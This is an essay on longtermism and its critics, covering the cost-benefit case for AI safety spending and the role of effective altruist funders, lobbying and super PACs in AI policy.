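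A puzzle about identity makes complaints between generations harder to state. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit pointed out that each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had met later or never met, someone else would exist instead. Few people alive now would have been born without railways and cars. Suppose a government rushes the development of AI, and as a result people in 2300 live under constant surveillance, though their lives are still worth living. With a slower policy, different people would have been born, so nobody living in 2300 could say that the government had made them worse off.

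Parfit answered that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. Greaves and MacAskill add that most damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born and whose identities depend on climate policy, and few would accept this as an excuse for doing nothing. That seems right, but for distant generations it means giving up the idea that a fair policy is one we could justify to each person affected. Some philosophers try to keep this idea by arguing that an act can violate a person's rights, such as a right not to be ruled by a tyrant, even if it also caused that person to exist.

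One generation could also settle which values prevail or who holds power for all later generations. Greaves and MacAskill imagine an authoritarian country that develops superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellions, an AI army rules out a coup, and before dying the leader hands control to an AI system with the same goals. Unlike every previous generation, people born under this regime could not undo any of their ancestors' mistakes. That would be an injustice apart from any effect on how well they lived, and they could complain of it even if the leader's values were fairly good.

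*On the Prospects of Longtermism* accepts that values could become permanent in this way, but doubts that longtermist values would, because people will remain partial to themselves and those close to them. MacAskill has since given the danger more weight. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he asks effective altruists to work on preventing AI-enabled coups and preserving democracy, as well as on AI safety, and to consider how advanced AI could benefit the world's poor as much as possible. Longtermists and their critics have the most in common here, since a permanent concentration of power would also harm poor people alive now.

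### The critics' case

The equity objection is to calculations like those in the table above. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $100 spent on AI safety does 40 trillion times as much good as $100 spent on bednets. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that even a 1 per cent chance, multiplied by endless future generations, outweighs anything that affects only the present, including human rights violations. They accept that future people matter, but object to a method that leaves out dignity and justice because nobody can put a number on them.

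Greaves and MacAskill are right about the arithmetic. Giving priority to the worst off would not change the result, because even if a gain to a poor person counted a thousand times as much, spending on the far future would still do 40 billion times as much good. They claim only that something else does far more good than saving a life from malaria, not that saving that life is a small thing. But someone who follows their ranking would have to spend the next dollar on the far future however bad poverty became, and this is what the critics find intolerable.

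Müller and Spielkamp also think the calculations favour dangers with a short, simple chain of causes. Abuses of human rights could weaken democracy, which could prevent countries from cooperating and leave them unable to stop a catastrophe. They consider this route to disaster comparably plausible and say longtermists give it much less attention, though they acknowledge that the claim needs research. If they are right, longtermists have reasons of their own to protect human rights today.

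Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, objects that longtermism leaves out past injustice. She argues that people can recognise many injustices only if they know the history behind them, and that a method that compares quantities of well-being ignores that history. One example is the colonial mining company that grew rich on uranium from the Belgian Congo. A longtermist would ask whether paying the miners' descendants would improve the future, but not whether the company owed them the money. Crary's point is good, but it applies equally to buying bednets, or to any view that looks only at consequences. Someone who cares about past wrongs has to add a separate principle of repair, whatever they think about the far future.

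The last part of the critique is that longtermism suits the powerful. Crary calls its reasoning a "gift to AI leaders", because it makes building advanced AI seem more important than the harm done along the way. She notes that Elon Musk has called *Astronomical Waste* probably the most important paper ever written. Müller and Spielkamp observe that the risk of extinction costs companies nothing in the near term, since profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), trace longtermism and several related movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive in the race to build advanced AI, and that this race harms marginalised groups and concentrates power while companies talk about safety and benefiting humanity. They want researchers to build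 systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test.

An argument's origins cannot show that it is false, although they may explain what its supporters overlook. *Astronomical Waste* is also an odd text for an AI company to rely on, because anyone who followed it would wait thousands of years for a small gain in safety, and no company does that. Concern about extinction has also led to proposals for treaties and bans that would be very expensive for the industry. The critics have a stronger case when they say that companies use the part of the argument that suits them, about a glorious future, while ignoring what it says about waiting. Crary's case is weaker where it rests on doubts that language models can act as agents, since they already do.

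Critics often quote a passage from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving a life there might have larger ripple effects on the future. He said in the same passage that the two lives matter about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards.

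Beckstead's defenders reply that other things are far from equal, because saving a life costs much less in poor countries. A bednet programme saves a life for about $4,000, while the US Department of Transportation will consider spending up to about $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The ripple effects of saving an American life would have to be almost 3,000 times as great as those of saving a life in a poor country to reverse the usual advice to help people in poor countries. It isn't clear that they are larger at all, since people in rich countries also do more to develop dangerous technology.

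That addresses the practical worry but not the moral one. On Beckstead's reasoning, if two people needed the same cheap medicine and only one could have it, the one living in the more productive economy would have the stronger claim. Most people think a rescuer should not choose which drowning person to save based on income. The passage is troubling because it follows quite naturally from the premise that long-term effects matter most, and a longtermist who wants to reject it needs a separate principle of equal treatment.

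### Tiny benefits and grave complaints

A more philosophical form of the objection does not depend on who finds longtermism convenient. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for a treatment that will save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A hundred million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance, saving 50 lives in expectation.

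Contractualists compare complaints one by one instead of adding them up. On the ex ante view, which looks at prospects, a patient who will almost certainly die has a far stronger complaint than someone who faces an extra risk of one in two million. Curran argues that the ex post view, which looks at eventual harms, doesn't favour the research either, even though the research saves more lives in expectation. The hundred million people would die together or not at all, so there is no outcome in which the research saves 50. If Arthur turns the patients away, he can't tell them that he expects to save someone else, because he is almost sure that he won't.

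Some philosophers allow lesser complaints to add up if they are serious enough. For example, preventing ten people from being paralysed might outweigh saving one life. To test whether tiny risks qualify, Curran imagines a man who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. He ought to cross, even though a car might hit him. Curran concludes that because he may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's life, tiny risks are too slight to count against a near-certain death, however many people face them.

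Greaves and MacAskill think this argument proves too much. One more British soldier in the Second World War made almost no difference to any particular person's prospects, yet many people think men had a duty to fight. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their examples do not involve leaving identified people to die, and this feature gives Arthur's choice its force.

Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* raises a more serious difficulty. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can either protect them or save one dying patient, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but her argument seems to favour saving Donald. She calls this a hard bullet to bite. Her best reply is that defences against volcanoes are known to work, so a government that keeps building them can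 expect to save lives eventually, whereas attempts to improve the very far future may not work at all, and waiting longer does not remove that doubt.

This reply distinguishes volcanoes from plans for the year 12,000 better than it distinguishes them from AI safety, which could succeed or fail within a decade. Curran's objection also depends on how much an action changes each person's prospects, rather than on when they live. If Arthur's hundred million people were all alive now, their complaints would be just as weak. But if a treaty could lower everyone's risk of death from 10 per cent to 5, each person would have a claim to a reduction of 5 percentage points, which is far larger than the risk of crossing a road. Curran's argument is therefore strongest against small donations with tiny effects, and much weaker against government action on a large risk.

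### Doubts about the numbers

The philosopher David Thorstad, who edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Barrett, doubts that reducing existential risk is worth nearly as much as longtermists say. In his simple model, every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and has value *v* if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises that value by *f* × *v*, so removing all of it is worth only as much as one century, because the survivors face the same risk in the next.

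Suppose the risk stays at 10 per cent a century and each century contains ten billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points, a hundredth of the total, is then worth 100 million lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the same cut would be worth 10²¹ lives. Longtermists can reply that the risk will not stay constant, because a well-designed superintelligence might prevent later disasters. That could be true, but it is an additional assumption, and most of the astronomical value depends on it.

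Thorstad also argues that chances to make a large and predictable difference to the far future are rare, though he regards asteroid detection as a plausible example. A historical thought experiment from Greaves and MacAskill gives his view some support. Medieval longtermists might have tried to spread Christianity by force and would probably have missed the value of science. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on the best evidence they have, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety research is as likely to do harm as good. They still list the treatment of such ignorance among the weakest points in their case, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and the reliance on very small probabilities. On their assumptions, a donor who gives $10,000 to AI safety has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

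### The case without future people

Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 8.2 million of the people alive now. Shulman and Thornley therefore argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter. They consider a ten-year American programme of AI safety research, vaccine development, monitoring for new pathogens and nuclear diplomacy, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They think the programme would make a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at least 0.1 percentage points less likely.

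That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount that figure by 7 per cent a year, treating every benefit as if it came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the extra years of life would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes the test even if only their interests count.

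The 0.1-point figure is a judgement by Shulman and Thornley, who think that, given what people know now, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 ways the decade might go. Their best guess is five times higher. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the programme would fail the most cautious version of their test.

But passing an American cost-benefit test does not make the programme the fairest use of the money. A 0.1-point cut would save five million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, which is 20 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. The test is easier to pass because it values each American life at millions of dollars. A government that gave equal weight to everyone alive would buy bednets first, although bednet programmes could use only a small part of the $400 billion.

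AI safety does better in this comparison than the programme as a whole. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which saves 82,000 people alive now at about $12,000 each, three times what it costs to save a life with bednets. If the risk is 5 per cent, the median estimate in a survey of researchers they cite, instead of the 0.1 per cent they assume, the cost falls to about $240 per life. These figures depend on everyone alive now still being alive at the time of the catastrophe, and nobody can verify that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. Still, someone who cares only about people alive today, and gives the farmer in Malawi the same weight as the executive in California, could reasonably support a good deal of AI safety work.

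### Where the views still part

Longtermists would keep spending after the benefits to living people no longer covered the cost. Shulman and Thornley describe how a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss might raise taxes on consumption, cut pensions and medical care, and pay researchers to abandon technologies that carried even a very small risk. Poor people would bear much of that burden, since they spend a larger share of their income and rely more on public services. Rawls's principle would forbid placing it on them if just institutions were already secure.

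Spending priorities would change too. Shulman and Thornley cite estimates by Toby Ord that put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, but the chance of one that permanently ends humanity's prospects at only 0.1 per cent. A government concerned with the living would spend heavily to prevent such a war. A strong longtermist government with the same budget would probably move some of that money to reducing risks from AI and pandemics. It would also build refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation, which would do almost nothing for most people alive today.

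Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics and persuade their fellow citizens to pay for anything beyond it. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for refuges. Shulman and Thornley expect this approach to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would, because it funds the cheapest and most effective measures first and later ones overlap with them. But "almost" may not satisfy a longtermist, since even on the most cautious estimate of the future's size, reducing the risk by another hundredth of a percentage point is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive. Their better argument is that voters would remove a government that imposed the costs of a strong longtermist policy, and that longtermists owe some respect to what their fellow citizens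 want.

The views differ most over delay. Suppose a two-year pause in AI development would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. It would save 82 million people alive now in expectation, but about 124 million would die of other causes during the pause. Counting each death equally, the pause would be worse for people alive now if AI would otherwise have prevented more than two-thirds of those deaths. A strong longtermist would accept even a 200-year pause for the same reduction in risk. Governments could make a long pause less harmful to the old and the ill by using the time to bring existing medicines and AI tools to people who still lack them.

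## The case for altruistic movements in AI policy

People who want governments to spend more on AI safety, whether for future generations or for themselves, have to persuade officials. Effective altruists have been working on this for about a decade. Their defenders say effective altruists speak for people who have no vote, and that without them governments would hear mostly from AI companies.

### Grants, fellowships and draft laws

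Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the main funder. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) reports that it had given $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI by 2023. Its grants for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The 2025 figure was less than a sixth of the $1 billion or more that it directed to all causes that year. For 2026 it has promised $1 billion to the health and poverty programmes that GiveWell recommends, up from an earlier promise of $175 million. It called the increase a one-off, according to a quotation in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

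Much of the AI funding goes to training people. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now takes about 100 people at a time. It reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at government institutes.

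Other organisations work closer to lawmakers. GovAI (2026), the institute that published the windfall clause, announced on 13 November that it had opened a permanent office in Washington. It hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. Seventeen people joined its three-month policy fellowship in summer 2026. It also runs a part-time course for people who work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. The Horizon fellowship helps people with technical backgrounds get jobs in government.

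Some groups draft laws before any legislator asks for them. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists a Responsible AI Act from the Center for AI Policy, a bill from the campaign group ControlAI and a treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post argues that an ambitious text should be ready in case an accident suddenly makes politicians willing to act. It also urges people who work in AI to visit their representatives' staff with a short memo, because staff often write the bills and don't know whom to trust.

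### People who have no vote

An American senator answers to the voters of one state, but most of the people whom American AI could harm live abroad or have not been born. ethanelasky advises visitors to lawmakers' offices to mention that they live in the district, because staff give priority to constituents. A farmer in Niger cannot do this, but altruists who live in the district can speak on her behalf.

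However, a court appoints guardians and can remove those who do the job badly. Nobody appointed effective altruists, and if they misjudge what people in 2300 will want, those people can't correct them. Advocates for people in other countries have less excuse for guessing, because they can ask those people what they want. One survey found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than Europeans and North Americans, which suggests that some of them would not want an American to demand a pause on their behalf.

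The argument is also weaker for extinction than it first appears, because American voters would die too. Their representatives already have a reason to prevent it, even if they would spend less on prevention than future generations would want. The interests of voters and foreigners conflict much more when governments divide money. A senator who sends every AI dividend to Americans pleases voters and deprives the farmer in Niger of a possible share. The lack of a vote is therefore a particularly good reason for altruists to lobby for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries, though such lobbying is a small part of what they do.

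### Safety as a public good

A lower chance of catastrophe is what economists call a public good. It protects people whether or not they paid for it, so no company can charge them for it, and companies provide too little of it. Suppose extra testing would cost a company $1 billion and prevent an average of $10 billion of damage worldwide. If the company would bear only a twentieth of that damage, testing would save it only $500 million, so it has a financial reason to skip the tests, even though they would leave the world $9 billion better off.

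Companies pay for some safety work because customers will not buy an assistant that leaks their data or deletes their files. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill estimates that a new technical safety researcher at some employers could earn about $1 million a year, including shares. Donors therefore add more when they pay for tests by outsiders, or for studies of regulation that might cost the companies money, than when they pay for research that companies want anyway. But most donations are small compared with the industry's spending. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025 came to about two cents for every $100 that five American companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

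Governments usually pay for public goods such as flood defences because they can tax everyone who benefits. The argument therefore supports private funding mainly while governments do too little, and also supports lobbying them to do more.

Donors can also make the problem worse. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, partly to gain influence over its approach to safety. Critics within the movement say the grant helped to speed up AI. Campos and Schiff report the defence that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or slightly earlier. If so, the grant did little harm, and any significant benefit depended on whether Open Philanthropy's influence changed what OpenAI did.

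### An early start

The movement's members and their allies studied the dangers of advanced AI long before most politicians had heard of them. MIRI began in 2000 aiming to build advanced AI faster, and turned to its dangers in 2005. Open Philanthropy started funding the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and GovAI began in 2016. When governments began seeking advice in 2023, there were few other specialists.

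Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense, disputes part of this history. He told VentureBeat in January 2024 that many officials had worked on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". He had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which invested in safety. Both accounts could be true, because the Pentagon was studying how to use its own systems responsibly, while MIRI was mostly studying whether people could control an AI smarter than they are.

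The people who worried early about advanced AI could be wrong about its dangers. Campos and Schiff note that only a minority of MIRI's early members had a background in technical AI research. Researchers also can't study past human extinctions the way flood engineers study past floods, because extinction can happen only once. But the people who worried early have a good record on at least the speed of AI progress. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, who spent most of his time there on global health, admits that he kept expecting progress to slow down, and that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had.

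This argument for listening to the movement also weakens with time. Governments, universities and companies now employ many people who understand AI's risks, and most of them gained that understanding independently of effective altruism.

### A counterweight to industry money

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaigning if it acts independently of the candidates. Most of the money came from two networks, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

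| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest disclosed donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman: $25 million each, counting the Brockmans as one | Anthropic: $20 million, which may not go to federal elections |
| Total it says it has raised | More than $140 million by April | $80 million by June |
| Spending for or against candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
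| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | About $15 million for |

The industry spending figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, and the safety total adds the amounts in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. The fundraising claims appear in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

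Leading the Future spent about $1.40 on candidates for every dollar from Public First. More than half of Public First's money went to a single race, in which Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress. In the other races, Leading the Future outspent Public First by more than two to one. Meta has its own groups, partly to fight state AI laws. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta committed $45 million to one and $65 million to two others. With Meta's money added to Leading the Future's, the opponents of stricter rules have about three times what Public First says it has raised.

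Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Almost all of Leading the Future's attack spending targeted Bores. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, explains that Leading the Future copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent large sums to punish candidates who favoured regulation. Candidates may fear such attacks less if they expect someone else to pay for their defence. A counterweight would then be useful even when its candidate loses, though this benefit is hard to measure. After the primaries, the AI networks were more cautious, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Sledge gives a different explanation for this caution, which is that the public had turned against data centres and AI.

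Neither network gained much from its spending in the general election. Leading the Future bet most on Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost to Annie Andrews after Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The networks did better in the primaries, but they often backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. In a survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked only 29th among 39 political issues (Fortune, 2026). In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia, who had resisted White House pressure to drop a bill on AI transparency, won a state Senate race partly by attacking the industry's election money (Axios, 2026, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). A candidate like Fiefia may have less need of a counterweight to that money than one whom voters barely know.

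It is also unclear how far this counterweight is altruistic. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to opponents of regulation (WYSU, 2026). The company's gift cannot pay for federal election campaigns, but it can cover other costs, which frees other money for campaigns. Public First Action, the non-profit behind the network, does not have to name its other donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises it for passing their money to super PACs. Some donors are probably effective altruists who expect no personal gain, but voters cannot check this.

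Matching the AI industry's political spending does not give more influence to people who have no money to spend. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, including Anthropic, and their executives and investors, and calls for an end to unlimited election spending by anyone. An altruistic movement could reasonably match the industry's spending under the current rules while campaigning to change them.

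### What the movement changed

Effective altruists have advised governments, worked in their institutes and helped write their laws. But people can take part in policymaking without changing any decisions, so evidence of influence has to include some idea of what would have happened without them.

California offers the clearest case. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored a bill called SB 1047. In California a sponsor helps write a bill and campaigns for it. SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025, after they reported, he signed a milder law, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents,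 and it protects employees who reveal dangers.

Without the first bill there would have been no veto, and probably no expert report at that time, so the movement's allies very likely brought about a law sooner. They had less success with its content, since the leading companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. However, MacAskill lists a right-wing backlash to SB 1047 among the reasons the movement is now controversial.

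The movement's involvement in British AI policy is easier to prove than its effect. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Paul Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board. Campos and Schiff name him, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei as three people who shaped the philanthropic field from 2015. The Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction appeared a month after the announcement, so it cannot explain the original decision. An earlier open letter calling for a pause may have contributed to the decision.

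Britain would probably have created an AI body even without the movement, because ChatGPT had made AI a political issue. But it might not have told that body to test models for dangerous abilities, and the tests would have been harder to run without people the movement had trained. The movement therefore plausibly helped shape the institute's work and supply its expertise. This is a smaller contribution than creating the institute, but a lasting one, since the institute has survived a change of government.

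The movement has achieved less in Congress. ethanelasky lists several federal bills on AI, most of them modest, and none had become law by mid-November 2026. Some drafts would license independent organisations to check AI systems. People involved in the drafting told ethanelasky that the bills might exclude non-profits, or any group funded by donors linked to AI companies. Such conditions might disqualify METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators. They could also exclude any group funded by Coefficient Giving, because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. This account relies on private conversations, but if it is accurate, the movement is far from controlling what Congress writes. It may still influence the final text, since few voters are watching and few politicians have fixed opinions.

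### MacAskill's wider agenda

MacAskill thinks effective altruists should broaden their work on AI. Safety research now has its own institutions and a good supply of recruits, while other questions have hardly any of either. His list includes coups, threats to democracy, the gradual loss of human control over institutions, AI that manipulates opinion, what character AI systems should have, whether they deserve legal rights or moral concern, and who should govern space.

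MacAskill suggests that about 15 per cent of the movement's people should work mainly outside its established causes for now, rising to 30 per cent or more. He wants work to continue on all the established causes, which are global health, animal welfare, AI safety and preventing pandemics. He concedes that the new fields do not yet have enough organisations to employ many people. One commenter replied that movements also need people who stay with a problem for years, and should not rush them on to the next idea. MacAskill answered that the movement should try to do the most good it can, and that it will lose much of its potential impact if it works on the wrong problems.

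MacAskill's list includes political power, since a coup or a failing democracy would leave most people with no say over AI. It does not include fair distribution of income, and he mentions benefits for the world's poor only as an example of how to rethink an existing cause.

International benefit sharing looks like a strong candidate for the movement's attention by its own tests. The sums could be enormous. Karnofsky expected others to work on inequality, and he was largely right in the case of Americans, since politicians and AI companies have proposed ways to share the gains with them. But those plans would give people in Malawi no enforceable share, so international sharing is still neglected.

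Some people connected with the movement work on sharing AI's benefits fairly. GovAI has published research on the windfall clause and on benefit sharing, and Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals on AI and health in poorer countries covers policy as well as research. Arizona State University stresses that the Coefficient Giving programme is not mainly for building new AI tools. The programme's budget is at most a fifth of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025.

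One could reply that the movement already redistributes far more than that through bednets and vaccines. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell says it expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in grants this year. For a child with malaria, that money is worth much more than a report on AI dividends. But the child's family depends on donors who may change their minds. Someone who believes everyone is owed a benefit from AI will want at least some of the movement's lobbyists to argue for a right that does not depend on donors' generosity.

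### Churches, charities and digital-rights groups

Other altruists have long campaigned for such rights, some with clear results. In the late 1990s, churches and development charities ran Jubilee 2000, a campaign to cancel the debts of poor countries. It had millions of supporters, whom politicians could not easily ignore, and in 1999 the leaders of the rich countries agreed to much deeper debt relief. The Catholic Church, which now also speaks about AI, has members in rich and poor countries, so it can hear directly from many people whom AI policy tends to overlook. Effective altruism has a much smaller and less varied membership. Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as an elite-led project and think it could learn from mass movements.

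Development charities have also campaigned for wider access to a new technology. Around 2000, combination treatment for HIV cost more than $10,000 a year, far more than most patients in Africa could afford. South African activists and Médecins Sans Frontières pushed for cheap copies of the patented drugs, and in 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the treatment for about $350 a year. AI differs because running a model keeps costing money, but challenging exclusive rights and finding another supplier could work for AI too. Chinese companies that publish their models are, in effect, already another supplier.

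Digital-rights groups use the courts. In poor neighbourhoods, the Dutch government used a system called SyRI that combined people's records to predict who might commit welfare fraud. A coalition of privacy groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life. The coalition's effect is easier to see than that of effective altruists in Britain, because the judges were ruling on its lawsuit. Lawsuits are much less useful against a catastrophe, because it could be too late by the time there were victims who could sue.

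These groups and the AI safety movement sometimes want the same thing. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. AI safety groups had opposed the freeze, as had child-safety campaigners, musicians and state attorneys general from both parties. With so many opponents, nobody can say how much the safety groups contributed, but they are very unlikely to have won 99 votes alone.

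## The case against altruistic movements in AI policy

Effective altruists depend much more on a few rich donors than churches and trade unions do, whose members pay for their campaigns. In early 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Many organisations got about 80 per cent of their budget from the foundation.

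### Power without election

Voters can vote against a senator whose AI policy they dislike, but they can't remove a donor like Dustin Moskovitz. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich describes the large private foundation as an odd institution for a democracy because it spends private wealth on public purposes, answers to neither customers nor voters, and can last forever. Tax deductions also make the public pay for part of each donation. If an American donor deducts $100 million from income taxed at 37 per cent, the government loses $37 million, and taxpayers who may disagree with the donor have to make up the difference.

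Reich still defends foundations that pay for discovery. They can fund long, risky experiments that companies find unprofitable and politicians cannot finish before the next election, and voters can then decide whether to adopt the results. The first grants for AI safety research fit this defence well, but paying people to draft laws or advise Congress does not, because donors then influence the decision that Reich wants to leave to voters.

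Other theorists doubt that good results can justify such power at all. Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), worries that philanthropy creates unequal relationships, in which people who need a donor's money have to defer to the donor's judgement. Theodore Lechterman, in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022), argues that citizens should decide shared matters together, so a donor who decides for them takes away their say, even if the donor chooses well. How strictly to regulate AI is surely one of these shared matters.

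In 2023 Politico reported on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) complained that most of the key players had links to several influential groups. An official who consults several of these groups may therefore hear the same opinion from each. Some projects also mix public and private money. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points out that governments, companies, investors and philanthropists jointly fund Britain's Alignment Project, so voters may struggle to tell who chose its priorities.

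If the democratic objection is sound, it applies to many other donors. The Gates Foundation gives away far more than Coefficient Giving and is one of the largest funders of the World Health Organization. The biggest donors to Leading the Future gave $25 million each to influence elections directly, which a private foundation may not do. Someone who objects to Moskovitz but not to these donors is probably objecting to his opinions. The objection applies less to trade unions, whose members pay the dues and can replace the leaders. Giving What We Can has more than 10,000 members, but they don't choose Coefficient Giving's grants.

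Defenders can reply that officials still make the laws, and voters can remove the officials. A donor who openly funds research adds arguments to the debate that anyone can answer. If altruistic donors withdrew, foreigners and future generations would still have no vote, and officials would hear more from the companies. This is a good reason to let the donors take part, but it doesn't justify letting one couple supply half of a field's money.

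### A narrow membership

In the movement's 2024 survey, about 69 per cent of respondents were male, 75 per cent were white and the average age was 32. Forlini reports that 70 per cent leaned left. Only about a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may be somewhat off, but no plausible error would make the movement resemble the people whom AI puts at risk, since more than three-quarters of humanity lives in Asia or Africa.

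Critics worry that young white men studying extinction may overlook the same dangers and take the same values for granted because they share a background, even though they can reason about the subject as well as anyone. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this case in *Democratising Risk* (2021), which argued that research on existential risk had relied on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines strong longtermism and total utilitarianism with the hope that technology will transform human nature.

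Few people hold all of these views, yet they can affect even how existential catastrophe is defined. Bostrom has counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. By that definition, a society that chose to do without superintelligence and lived contentedly for a million years might count as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to use a wider range of methods and to let the public help decide which risks to take.

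Cremer later wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, and that they had worried about losing funding. Effective altruists can answer that they discussed the paper at length on their forum, and that in 2022 they ran a contest with about $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement, which few political movements do. But a prize for criticism doesn't protect researchers who depend on the people they criticise for their next grant.

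In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community sustains itself by looking at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read the forum, take advice from 80,000 Hours, win a prize and then join a fellowship that the same donor funds, and sharing the community's assumptions helps at each step.

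All this could also be true of a community whose beliefs are correct. Doctors, for example, also train and fund one another. A better test is whether outsiders reach similar conclusions, and some do. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for decades before the movement existed, also fears that people will lose control of AI. His view supports the community's basic worry, but not its judgement about which policies to back or how much to spend.

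*Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that funding itself has become the movement's purpose. It reports that Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. The article describes the resulting conferences, think tanks and fellowships as a playground and safety net for a privileged few. It also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests, because the field is no longer neglected and nobody has a reliable technical plan for solving the problem.

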